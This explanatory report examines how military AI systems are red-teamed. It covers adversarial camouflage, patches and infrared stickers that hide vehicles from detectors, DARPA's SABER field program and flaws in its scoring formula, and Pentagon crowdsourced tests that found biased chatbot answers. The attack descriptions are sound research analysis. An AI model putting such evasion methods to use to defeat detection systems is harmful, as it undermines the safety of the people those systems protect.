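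Testing the effects of natural conditions also keeps testers from overestimating an attack's effect. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of plain vehicles in clear air, 60 percent of plain vehicles in haze, and 25 percent of patterned vehicles in haze. A tester who compared the last score with the first would attribute a loss of 65 percentage points to the pattern, although haze alone accounts for 30 of them. The tester needs to test plain vehicles in haze to measure the effect of haze, and patterned vehicles in clear air to learn whether the pattern reduces detection more there than in haze.

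The two effects can also combine in ways that separate tests would miss. For example, haze might lower a truck's score from 0.62 to 0.55, and a pattern might lower it to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.50, the truck would trigger an alert in either test. If the reductions add up, the score with both would be 0.47 and there would be no alert. Haze or blur could instead weaken the pattern's effect by washing out the fine detail it depends on.

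Fang and colleagues' results suggest that a defender shouldn't rely on blur to defeat adversarial camouflage. They applied a smoothing filter to ground-level photographs of their camouflaged vehicles, where the attack had cut detection accuracy (AP50) from 85.6 to 15.0 percent. Smoothing raised it only to 21.4 percent, and a stronger noise-removal method raised it to 29.8 percent. The researchers think the attack survived because it changes the whole vehicle's appearance rather than relying on fine speckle. Smoothing removes detail, as a dirty lens does, though the two effects aren't the same.

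NRTK only approximates haze. It lowers contrast using an estimated sky color and a map of the distance to each part of the scene, and without that information it mostly makes the image paler. It doesn't model how haze affects different wavelengths, so a result for an ordinary camera is weak evidence about an infrared one. Kitware recommends the haze module for early screening, which seems the right use, followed by tests on pictures taken in real bad weather.

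### How much of the effect survives outside the computer

An attack developed on a computer can be weaker in the field. The simulator may render light inaccurately, the printer may change the colors, the camera may be too far away, or the enemy may use a different model. In the table below, a higher percentage of cars hidden or a lower AP50 indicates a stronger attack. The AP50 figures are averages across two ways of coloring the cars, so they differ slightly from those above.

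| What changed | Attack result under the original conditions | Attack result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic simulator, unlimited pattern (Yeghiazaryan and colleagues) | 96% of detected cars hidden | 70% hidden |
| More realistic simulator, most practical pattern (Yeghiazaryan and colleagues) | 13% hidden | 45% hidden |
| Unfamiliar detectors, camouflage optimized on Faster R-CNN (Fang and colleagues) | AP50 of 22.9% | 19.3% to 33.7% |
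| Unfamiliar detectors, camouflage optimized on ViTDet (Fang and colleagues) | AP50 of 12.4% | 11.4% to 38.6% |

The first row shows the loss most people would expect, but the second shows a gain. The practical pattern, which used a few fixed colors in coarse blocks and left the windows clear, worked much better in the realistic simulator than in the one where the researchers had optimized it. A similar random pattern also improved, from 3 to 20 percent, so part of the gain probably came from detectors that performed poorly on the new images regardless of what was on the cars. These detectors had been trained on simulated pictures and were mediocre to begin with, scoring 50 to 63 percent AP on real photographs, while versions trained on real photographs scored more than 80 percent.

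Fang and colleagues' attack remained surprisingly effective against detectors it had not been optimized on. Camouflage optimized on one detector cut the AP50 of every other detector they tested from at least 95 percent on clean images to below 40 percent. In two cases, another detector did worse than the one they had targeted. The Fraunhofer pattern's effect varied more between detectors. Across several generations of the YOLO family, it lowered AP by an average of 0.37, ranging from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least.

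These tests probably overstate how easy it would be to fool an enemy's unknown model. The YOLO models have similar designs and were trained on the same public data. The detectors in Fang and colleagues' test had probably all been trained on the same New Zealand imagery too, given how well they performed on it. A military detector trained on secret pictures of tanks could have quite different weaknesses, or some of the same ones, and public experiments can't show which.

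#### Printing, distance and real cameras

The Fraunhofer pattern depends heavily on its colors. When the researchers kept the shapes but swapped the color palette, the pattern lost most of its effect, and it remained effective only with small changes to a single color. Dye, mud or a season in the sun might weaken it similarly. The researchers left physical tests for later and stated that they were not claiming physical stealth.

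Woo and Lee tested their patches both on screen and in print. On screen, the best arrangement was a set of strips around the car, which cut the detector's average confidence that an object was there by 85.51 percent. Outdoors, a printed patch on the roof did better because it stayed visible more consistently. They scored the printed patches on a different measure, so the percentage of the effect lost between the screen and outdoor tests can't be calculated. The change in ranking matters more, because a tester who printed only the best on-screen arrangement would have underestimated the threat.

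Distance limits an attack because a patch covers fewer pixels when the camera is farther away. Fang and colleagues used aerial photographs with a resolution of 12.5 centimeters per pixel, so a patch one meter square covers eight pixels by eight. At twice the distance, it would cover four by four with the same camera, and most of the detail in its pattern would be lost. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues thought that the small roof patches in earlier studies would be ineffective at the resolution they used. Camouflage over the whole vehicle suffers less from distance, which is one reason to expect it to work better.

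Fang and colleagues also ran a physical test in a nearly dark room, projecting camouflage onto 3D-printed vehicle models 18 centimeters long. The camouflage hid the vehicle in all 15 images. If the images were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 82 percent.

The criterion for success was also lenient. Fang and colleagues counted a vehicle as hidden if it scored below 0.948 in the aerial scenes or 0.806 in the ground-level ones, because those thresholds had worked best on ordinary images. Some camouflaged vehicles counted as hidden may have scored 0.55 or 0.7, and an operator who set the threshold at 0.50 might have received an alert for them.

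### Why a defender can't count on the loss

Some attacks work well on real objects, so discounting a laboratory success rate for real-world conditions does not show that a fielded system is fairly safe. The best example is *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), a study with no stated military purpose, which tested stickers on two real cars using 3,688 infrared images taken from various angles and distances, above and below ground. With the engines running, the detector missed the cars in 91.49 percent of images. It missed them in 6.21 percent when the stickers were replaced with random shapes cut from the same kind of material, and in 0.66 percent when the cars were bare. After the engines had been off for an hour, the stickers still worked 88.42 percent of the time.

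This is a stronger physical test than any of the defense experiments above, with real vehicles, thousands of images and two controls. However, it used only two cars of one model, in parking lots, with the camera on a tripod between one and two meters high. It shows that a physical attack can keep most of its effectiveness under favorable conditions, but not whether the same would hold for a tank that a drone sees from a kilometer away.

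The success rate per image also differs from the chance that a car escapes detection altogether, because a drone watching the car will take many pictures and one detection may be enough to raise an alert. If each image were independent, a car that escaped detection in 91.49 percent of images would get through ten images undetected only 41 percent of the time. But neighboring images are very similar, so missed detections probably cluster. The detector might miss the car throughout a pass from one side but find it easily from the other. For a defender, the longest stretch without a detection would be more informative than the average success rate.

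Wang and colleagues defended a detector by blacking out the backgrounds of some training images and putting random patches on the cars, so that it learned to rely on the car itself. With fewer than 1,000 training images, they raised the detector's confidence in attacked cars by up to 0.32 compared with the best existing defenses, while keeping it above 0.90 for ordinary cars. The improvement held against printed patches. They also tested the defense against attackers who knew about it, which is the right standard given how JPEG compression failed.

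Attackers can test patterns before using them, an advantage that no training method removes. An army can print 20 patterns, photograph them with its own drones in bad weather, and send only the best one to the front. The loss of effectiveness between screen and field is an average over all the patterns researchers tried, but the defender will mostly face the ones that worked best outdoors. The only way to learn how a particular system performs against those is to attack it outdoors with its own cameras, software and crew, as DARPA set out to do.

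## DARPA's field experiments with an operational AI red team

Through its SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA wants to attack complete AI systems outdoors, in conditions close to combat. It announced the program on January 29, 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). Over 24 months, a red team is to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone, in eight experiments of about a week each, and record how much worse each one performs. This would fill the largest gap in the evidence, because exercises with whole forces don't measure the AI, and laboratory tests leave out the rest of the system. DARPA had released no results by early December 2026.

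### Why DARPA calls the risk unknown

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. They have since found ways to poison training data, copy models, and print patterns that hide objects from them. According to DARPA's web page for its SABER program, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

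DARPA points out in its call for proposals that most studies skip the work of getting access to the system under attack. An enemy would have to steal the model's parameters, or work without them, and then get an altered object in front of the right camera. Suppose an attacker must copy the model, compute a pattern, print it accurately, and place it within view of the vehicle's camera, and each step succeeds 80 percent of the time. The whole attack then works only 41 percent of the time, but a laboratory that tested only the pattern would report 80 percent.

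The extra steps also give the attacker more places to start. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". The defender could therefore do better or worse in a field test than the laboratory results suggest.

DARPA's premise is too strong if it covers every way of fooling a model. Eight Marines evaded one of the agency's own detectors outdoors, and stickers hid two real cars from an infrared detector. But the Marines faced an early prototype in a one-day game, and the cars were in parking lots. Nobody has published a test in which attackers had to gain access to a complete military system, compute an attack on its AI and deliver it in the field. Judging by the public record, the premise seems right for attacks of that kind.

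DARPA would also learn something useful if the attacks mostly failed. It worries that laboratory results may make the military reluctant to adopt AI, and if a vehicle kept driving through a week of serious attacks, that would be a good reason to take those results less seriously.

### Who attacks and who keeps score

The red team combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare methods, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE. Physical methods change what is in front of the sensor, for instance with printed patterns or projected light. Adversarial-AI methods calculate which patterns will work against a model. Hackers can copy a model or tamper with its data, and electronic-warfare specialists can disturb a sensor with emissions. DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of such steps that ends in an AI failure. Bastian told bidders that no earlier work had combined all four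 methods in one chain.

Contractors develop the individual attacks, and one contractor is responsible for combining them into a common toolkit. An early notice in SAM Daily (2025) described the toolkit as equipment for future AI red teams across the Pentagon and the wider US government. Bastian wants to eventually have a software agent that recommends which attacks to try based on a description of a system.

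The blue teams lend systems they have already built and support the experiments. DARPA's program does not include improving those systems, although DARPA said in its FAQ that it would share feedback with the blue teams. SABER could therefore find a weakness without testing whether a repair worked. The failure of JPEG compression as a defense suggests that retesting matters a lot.

A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and measures the results. DARPA expected to draw the team from national laboratories, federally funded research centers and similar bodies. This arrangement is convenient but not ideal, because the SABER score mostly measures the performance of the same team that runs the evaluation. In the NIST approach to red teaming, a neutral white team referees. The government team's members have no product to sell, and DARPA may have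 separated the evaluators from the attackers in practice, but the call for proposals does not require that separation.

DARPA's formal hypothesis is that a red team with the newest PACE tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. Because the hypothesis is about the red team's effectiveness, it could hold even if the vehicle being tested were nearly impossible to fool, provided the new tools helped the team establish that.

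### Which attacks count

DARPA classifies attacks by method and by what fails as a result. An attack is in scope only if it acts on the system's AI components.

| Method | Effect on an AI component | Effect on another component |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking or electronic warfare | In scope: breaking into a database to poison training data | Out of scope: taking direct control of a vehicle's steering |
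| Attack that uses AI techniques | In scope: a computed pattern that misleads a camera's model | Out of scope: AI-assisted hacking of ordinary software |

The scope includes hackers who change a model's parameters so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but not those who send commands directly to the steering, even though the effect on soldiers waiting for supplies would be the same.

The rule exists because the Pentagon has established procedures for testing systems against hackers but nothing comparable for attacks on AI. Without the rule, the red team could spend the week on whatever ordinary hack it knew best, and DARPA would learn little about AI. The rule also limits what the results can mean, because an enemy will choose the easiest way to stop the vehicle. Even if SABER found that the AI was very hard to fool, the vehicle might still be easy to stop by other means.

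Some of DARPA's answers to bidders make the scope less clear. Tampering with the software that runs a model is in scope, as are attacks on communication pathways if they affect the AI, but cyberattacks on the blue team's command posts are not. One bidder asked about an input that the AI handles correctly but that exploits a weakness in downstream software, and DARPA replied that this would count if it had the intended operational effect. Evaluators will probably have to decide some cases individually, and counting attacks too generously would make the AI look more vulnerable than it is.

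SABER covers what DARPA calls discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by labeling the objects in a picture. It excludes chatbots and other generative AI. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies were already red-teaming large language models but were paying little attention to "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems.

#### How much the red team knows

Under the call for proposals, the red team would receive no passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model parameters before an attack. But DARPA said in the FAQ that it would experiment with every level of access from white-box to hidden-box, and a white-box attacker has the parameters by definition. DARPA also said it would provide different amounts of information to examine the effect of access, so it seems more likely that it relaxed the original rule for some tests than that the red team had to get the parameters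 by stealing the model.

A better experiment would deliberately vary the attackers' access to the model. If an attack slowed the vehicle by 50 percent when the attackers knew everything about the model and by 5 percent when they knew nothing, keeping the model secret would be a very good defense. If the figures were 50 and 45 percent, secrecy would help little, and the Army would have less reason to worry about a captured vehicle. No exercise or laboratory study described so far has made this comparison on a complete military system.

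DARPA also planned to test data poisoning and to include working equipment for retraining a model. A bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely train on the poisoned examples, and DARPA gave no guarantee. This is realistic, because poisoning fails if developers never collect the bad data or if they filter it out. But it also makes a failed attempt harder to interpret. The model may have trained on the data without being affected, or the data may never have reached it, and evaluators would have to trace the data to find out which.

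The experiments are also meant to vary how conspicuous the attacks are. A large printed panel beside a track may work well against software but be useless in war if a passing soldier pulls it down.

### A ground vehicle and a drone

Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses existing tools to set a baseline. It tries the contractors' new tools in the other three and can learn from each round.

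| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Program months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| Planned site | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical camera, possibly thermal |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

#### Slowing a vehicle down

The ground vehicle has to drive itself across rough terrain to a set destination, and the red team tries to slow it. The Army wants such vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate casualties, and Bastian told SIGNAL Media that they need thorough red-teaming before full-scale deployment.

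The vehicle's software determines the vehicle's position, builds a three-dimensional grid of the surroundings from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and labels what the grid contains. It then estimates which ground the vehicle can cross and how certain that estimate is, and its planners choose a route and speed. An attack on the labels can therefore slow the vehicle without damaging it. If the software labels tall grass as rock, or can't distinguish between them, the vehicle may brake or take a longer route.

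Average speed is a sensible measure for that kind of attack because it is easy to record and gives a number for every run instead of a pass or fail. But it could miss the most dangerous errors. A vehicle that fails to recognize a ditch will maintain its speed until it drives in, so a red team that wrecked the vehicle might score worse than one that only slowed it down. Evaluators therefore need a rule for failed runs, such as counting them as zero speed.

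The experiment also needs a control for the objects the red team brings, because a board beside the track might slow a vehicle that drives cautiously, whatever is printed on it. To measure the effect of a computed pattern, evaluators should also run the vehicle past a blank board of the same size, just as laboratories compare computed patterns with random ones.

Changes in terrain could also mislead the evaluators, since Bastian planned to make the driving environment harder over the course of the experiments. Suppose the vehicle averages 10 meters per second on easy ground and 6 on hard ground, and an attack reduces its hard-ground speed to 5. If the evaluators used the easy-ground speed as the baseline, the attack would seem to have halved the vehicle's speed, but the actual reduction would be 17 percent. They need to measure a new baseline without an attack in every experiment.

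DARPA has not publicly named the vehicle. One bidder called it RACER, the name of a DARPA program for fast off-road driving, and the agency did not correct the name when it answered the bidder's question. DARPA (2024) listed the University of Washington and the company Overland AI as one of RACER's two remaining teams, which would fit the Seattle site. RACER has since ended with an eighth experiment at Fort Irwin, according to DARPA. If SABER inherited one of RACER's vehicles, the evaluators should have years of speed data from tests without an attacker.

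#### Attacking a drone's backup plan

Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and an enemy can jam that link. The blue team in the second exercise is adding AI so that a drone can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission without it. SABER is meant to test whether this defense against electronic warfare creates a new weakness. The blue team would gain little if an enemy could fool the AI as easily as it could jam the radio.

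DARPA deliberately chose two very different systems. The vehicle sees from the ground and follows fairly predictable paths, while the drone can approach from any direction. The vehicle may carry its own lights, and the drone relies on ambient light. Bastian reasons that methods effective across this range should also apply to new battlefield systems.

That is a reasonable hope, but two systems are too few to confirm it. The vehicle and the drone differ in viewpoint, sensors, lighting and movement, so if an attack worked on the vehicle and failed on the drone, nobody could tell which difference was responsible without further tests. Success on both would be better evidence, though still from only two cases.

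### How the score works

DARPA combines damage, time and cost into a single score for the effectiveness of the red team:

R = 1 / (w_P P + w_T T + w_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, so a lower P means more damage. A vehicle that averages 10 meters per second normally and 6 under attack has a P of 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights w_P, w_T and w_C add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in a given operation. R has no upper limit, but it is never below 1 because the weighted sum can't exceed 1.

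Compared with the first experiment, the targets are increases of 10 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. Both exercises have the same targets, although DARPA may change the weights between the two exercises.

For example, suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, and the first experiment gives P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4. Then

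R = 1 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 1 / 0.525 ≈ 1.90

The red team can reach each target by doing more damage, by working faster and more cheaply, or by doing some of both. The table shows how much improvement each approach would require on its own.

| Experiment | Target for R | P needed if time and cost don't change | T + C needed if damage doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
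| Second (+10%) | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Third (+20%) | 2.29 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Fourth (+40%) | 2.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

To gain 40 percent through damage alone, the red team has to cut the vehicle's speed under attack from 60 to 30 percent of normal. DARPA would record the same improvement if the team left the speed at 60 percent and reduced the sum of time and cost from 0.9 to 0.3.

### What the score rewards

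It makes sense to count time and cost, because an attack that takes three months to prepare is no use against a convoy that leaves tomorrow, and an enemy can repeat a cheap attack in many places. DARPA set no limit on computing power but planned to include it in the score, which should discourage the red team from relying on a data center that an enemy unit wouldn't have.

However, a red team can get a high R without doing any damage if T and C are low enough. If it does nothing, the vehicle drives normally, so P is 1, and T and C are both 0. With the weights above, R is 1/0.5, or 2.0, which is higher than the 1.90 for the attack that cut the vehicle's speed by 40 percent.

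Doing nothing scores 1/w_P, where w_P is the weight given to performance. If DARPA gave performance a weight of 0.3 and time and cost 0.35 each, the original attack would score 2.02 and doing nothing would score 3.33, a gain of 65 percent and well past the final target. No serious team would submit an empty attack, but the formula also favors weak attacks that are quick and cheap over strong ones that take some effort. DARPA could avoid the problem by requiring a minimum amount of damage before an attack receives a score. The published formula has no such requirement.

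Practice alone would also raise the score. The second printed pattern usually takes less time than the first, because the team has already set up the printer and written the software. By month nine, the red team will have studied the same system for most of a year. A 40 percent gain would therefore only weakly support DARPA's hypothesis about new tools, unless a team with the same amount of practice but only the old tools did worse.

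The red team also has some reason to want a poor result in the first experiment, because its targets are percentages of that baseline and DARPA will decide how to rescale time and cost only after seeing it. DARPA told bidders to expect little or no contribution from the new contractors at that stage. Nothing suggests that anyone plans to underperform, but an outside referee would make deliberate underperformance easier to rule out.

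A DARPA video, transcribed in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*, presents SABER as a way to gather evidence about operational security risks, but the score, R, measures how much the red team improves. R could rise by 40 percent while the risk to the vehicle stayed the same. Someone deciding whether to deploy the vehicle would learn more from P, T and C reported separately, preferably in meters per second, hours and dollars.

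#### The drone's failure rate

In his slides for bidders, Bastian defines P as N/B, where B is a measure for the system without an attack and N is the measure under attack. For the ground vehicle, both are average speed. For the drone, he lists the mission success rate as B but the mission failure rate as N, which would move the score in the wrong direction.

Suppose the drone normally completes 80 percent of its missions. One attack reduces that to 48 percent and a stronger one to 20 percent. Time and cost are the same as in the earlier example.

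| Attack | P using success rate under attack | R | P using failure rate under attack | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (48% succeed) | 0.48/0.80 = 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.52/0.80 = 0.65 | 1.82 |
| Stronger (20% succeed) | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 | 2.86 | 0.80/0.80 = 1.00 | 1.38 |

Using the failure rate gives the stronger attack the lower score. An attack that made every mission fail would give a P of 1.25, outside DARPA's specified range of 0 to 1.

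The call for proposals defines P as the ratio of the system's performance measure with an attack to the same measure without one, so the drone's success rate belongs in both the numerator and the denominator. Bastian's definition of N on the same slide, performance "with red degradation", is consistent with this. The table probably gives the failure rate by mistake, or because that is what the red team is trying to increase.

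Bastian also labels 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk" on the slide, which is harder to explain because 1/R falls as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. In the worked example, it drops from 0.525 to 0.375 when the vehicle's speed under attack falls from 60 to 30 percent of normal. It would make more sense as a measure of how hard the system is to attack, and anyone who sees a published 1/R should check whether a higher value means more or less risk.

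### A week may be too short to detect a 10 percent gain

Each mission in the drone exercise will either pass or fail, and measuring a success rate well takes many missions. Suppose the blue team completes 20 of 25 missions without an attack, then 12 of 25 under attack. P is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. With so few missions, the 95 percent confidence interval for P runs from about 0.38 to 0.94, assuming the missions are independent. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.4, R could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4.

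The targets for the second and third experiments, 2.10 and 2.29, both lie inside that range, so the red team could reach them by luck or miss them despite a real improvement. Comparing two experiments adds the uncertainty of the second to that of the first. Only the 40 percent target would stand out from this uncertainty, and only slightly.

DARPA has not published how many runs it plans. Fifty missions in a week seems feasible for small drones, but the red team also wants to vary its access level, the type of attack and how conspicuous the attack is. Testing four access levels with 50 missions each would take 200 missions, and covering different weather would take more. The ground exercise should need fewer runs if the vehicle's normal speed is fairly steady, because a drop from 10 meters per second to 6 would then be obvious after a handful of runs.

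Evaluators could learn more from each drone flight by also recording partial results, such as how many targets the drone identified or how far it flew before it went wrong. They would need to choose those measures in advance, because anyone who checks enough measures afterwards will usually find one that improved.

### Who won the contracts

Three contractors are publicly known. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a database of federal contracts. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists $3,888,370 for BAE Systems. Both contracts run from February 1, 2026, to January 31, 2028. Both entries show 51 bids, which fits Bastian's remark to SIGNAL Media that the interest had blown him away.

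The third is Kitware, the company behind the Pentagon's haze-simulation toolkit. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4. It leads work on physical-world attacks together with Scientific Systems Company, which has experience with autonomous systems. Kitware will also take part in the field tests. DARPA has not said publicly which contractor is responsible for combining the attacks into one toolkit.

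The three contracts total about $12.6 million over two years, less than half of Squad X's smallest annual budget between 2016 and 2019. The whole program costs more, because that figure excludes the government team, the blue teams and any unannounced contractors. Still, $12.6 million is a small budget for eight field experiments that require hackers, printers, electronic-warfare equipment and people with Secret clearances.

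DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". It is paying contractors to attack AI systems, though they may well use what they learn to build protections. Some of the publicity nevertheless describes the work as defense. Military & Aerospace Electronics headlined its article *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware's announcement mentions techniques to protect against attacks.

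DARPA reimburses BAE's costs instead of paying a fixed price because, according to its award notice, there is limited or no historical data for estimating how much work the project will take. This is weak evidence for the premise that nobody has done such tests before, since the agency has blanket approval to use this type of contract for all its research.

### What had happened by December 2026

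DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first two contracts began about three months later. If February 2026 was the program's first month, the published schedule puts the ground-vehicle experiments at the end of June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The drone experiments would run from March to November 2027. Kitware did not announce its contract until May, so the actual dates may be later.

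On that schedule, three of the four ground experiments should have taken place by early December 2026. DARPA has not publicly confirmed any of them. No baseline speed, value of P or score has been published.

Given SABER's secrecy rules, the silence is very weak evidence of how the experiments went. DARPA also has a reason for secrecy beyond protecting American vehicles, because a successful attack could be useful as a weapon as well as a test. When a bidder asked about attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". DARPA seems more likely to announce that the red team met its 40 percent target than to publish the vehicle's speed under attack. Such an announcement would not show whether the team had done any more damage or had just become quicker and cheaper.

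The detailed results are more likely to go to the organizations that DARPA wants to take over the method. DARPA named the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the Army office that supplies simulated threats for testing, and SIGNAL Media also lists the National Security Agency. The operational test office in particular might find a working procedure more useful than any single score, because it judges whether new weapons work before the military buys them in quantity.

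## Crowdsourced testing of chatbots by the Pentagon's AI office

SABER excludes chatbots, but the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) had already tested some in 2024, using crowds instead of a specialist team. Members of the public competed for cash by finding discriminatory answers. Later that year, more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The CDAO counts both exercises as pilots of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. The exercises produced many examples of bad answers but no public figure for how often such answers occur.

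### A cash contest for biased answers

The idea came from bug bounties, which the Pentagon has run since 2016 and in which an organization pays outsiders to report security flaws. In July 2023 the CDAO sought a company to run similar bounties for bias in AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs*, the contractor would vet the testers, evaluate their submissions and suggest fixes. It was also supposed to enable other parts of the Pentagon to run their own bounties.

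The contest opened on January 29, 2024, with $24,000 in prize money. Anyone could register, with or without coding experience. The CDAO worked with the companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd and the group BiasBounty.AI. It announced an end date of February 27, but DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* noted that the event's website listed March 11. The target was an open-source chatbot, and testers had to invent plausible military uses for it.

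*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* is the most detailed account, written by the winner, securingdev, who worked at GitHub at the time. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a prize round, and most of the money went to the top three. The other 32 shared less than $12,000, an average of under $375 each. Testers typed prompts into a chat window and pressed a button to report a biased answer. Bugcrowd's staff tried to reproduce each finding and gave it a priority, and ConductorAI scored it against a rubric.

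securingdev submitted 150 findings. He asked the chatbot to choose people from a roster for officer training, to decide whose whistleblower complaints should go to senior officials, and to pick companies whose proposals should advance. He reports that it discriminated against pregnant women, favored companies led by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names, and often answered an imagined superior officer with "yes, sir!" It gave women human-resources work and men software development. When he asked it to select people for a medical research project, it chose young men even though his prompt told it to pick a diverse group.

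That last example is among the most persuasive because the prompt set the standard that the answer failed to meet. A judge would have to know what a fair answer looked like to assess most of the others.

#### How the judges decided

The judges had no clear definition of bias to work from. The Pentagon's call for contractors had described it as systematic errors arising from incorrect assumptions. The contest's brief, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, used "the legal notion of bias", meaning a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects. But the brief's next sentence defined AI bias as "prejudice or unfair inaccuracies" in what a model predicts or does.

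Judges using those definitions can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. The chatbot told securingdev that women were "likely to be caretakers in the home", which he considered clear evidence of bias. The judges dismissed several such findings because the answers contained words like "may" or "likely". A judge who applied the legal definition could reasonably say the sentence about women affected nobody, while one looking for prejudice could just as reasonably accept the finding.

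In other cases Bugcrowd reproduced a finding, but "the client" decided the answer wasn't biased and gave no reason. securingdev was angriest about a dozen or so findings from the qualifying round. Bugcrowd had rated them Priority 3, while ConductorAI's score implied the more serious Priority 2. When he asked Bugcrowd to correct the mismatch, it marked the findings "Not Applicable" instead. He thinks they would have earned points if he hadn't asked.

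This account comes from one contestant, and the companies have not published a reply. But he won, so he had less reason than most to blame the judges, and he also praises the organizers for attempting something new. He says they had no system for classifying findings and no clear guidelines on what counted as biased. Just before the prize round, ConductorAI changed some of the rules to steer testers toward the findings it wanted, so counts from the two rounds measure somewhat different things.

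Bugcrowd later turned the work into a commercial service. Its announcement says the Pentagon project included rules for classifying and detecting bias flaws and rating their severity. Both accounts could be right if the companies wrote those rules during or after the contest. The announcement quotes ConductorAI's founder calling the partnership "highly successful", but it doesn't give the total number of valid findings or name the chatbot.

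### What ten identical answers prove

securingdev supported his findings with a statistical argument. He recorded the chatbot choosing the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and wrote that random choice would do this less than 0.06 percent of the time.

The true probability is far lower. There are ten ways to choose three people from five. Whatever the chatbot picks first, each later random pick has a one in ten chance of matching it, so the chance that all nine repeats match is

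(1/10)^9 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. The statement "less than 0.06 percent" is correct, but it understates the case by a factor of 600,000. securingdev doesn't show his calculation. The chance that one particular person appears in all ten random selections is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, so he may have worked that out and misplaced a decimal point.

Even a probability of one in a billion is only evidence that the chatbot wasn't choosing at random. A fair judge wouldn't choose at random either, and would pick the same three candidates every time if only those three of the five were qualified. The chatbot may instead have picked the first three names on the list, which would be a poor way to select officers but not discrimination.

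Repetition is especially weak evidence with a chatbot. The software that runs a language model usually adds some randomness to its choice of words, but the operator can turn this down until the same prompt nearly always gets the same answer. Ten runs then provide little more information than one because the attempts, like those of the Marines who all faced the same detector on the same day, are not independent.

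A biased chatbot can also be inconsistent. For example, one that gave each man a 65 percent chance of selection and each equally qualified woman a 50 percent chance would rarely choose the same three people ten times in a row. A tester who looked for repetition would therefore miss the bias.

#### Swapping the trait

To show bias, a tester needs to change the protected trait and keep everything else the same. For example, the tester could give the chatbot a roster in which one candidate's file mentions that she is pregnant, then give it the same roster without that line in a new conversation. The chatbot's selection might still change by chance, so the tester would repeat the comparison with many different rosters.

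Here are invented results for 100 rosters, each run once in both versions:

| What happened to the candidate | Number of rosters |
|---|---|
| Selected in both versions | 50 |
| Rejected in both versions | 30 |
| Selected only without the mention of pregnancy | 17 |
| Selected only with the mention of pregnancy | 3 |

The chatbot selected the candidate 67 times when the file didn't mention pregnancy and 53 times when it did, a difference of 14 percentage points. Only the 20 rosters on which the result changed help to show whether the difference is due to chance. If pregnancy made no difference, the changes should go in each direction about equally often, and the probability that 17 or more of the 20 would go against the pregnant candidate is about 0.13 percent. Securingdev's figure doesn't measure this probability.

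The tester should also swap an irrelevant detail, such as one common surname for another from the same ethnic group. If that also changes the selection rate by 14 points, the chatbot is just unstable. People still have to judge when a trait may lawfully affect selection, since armed forces set age limits for some jobs.

securingdev seems to have understood the principle. He writes that he ended up holding a set of factors constant and changing the one under test, so some of his 150 findings may include proper swaps. He published the result for repetition, though, and a swap would have been much better evidence. The companies could have required one with every submission about a choice between people. That would have given the judges something firmer to assess than whether an answer sounded prejudiced, and they could have accepted a finding without agreeing on a theory of bias.

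### Military clinicians test three chatbots

For its other pilot, the CDAO recruited people familiar with the work. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's electronic health systems. The Defense Health Agency says the exercise took place in the fall of 2024. The Pentagon announced the results on January 2, 2025.

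The US Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering requests for medical advice. In a summary, a model might leave out an allergy or invent a diagnosis. The participants recorded more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

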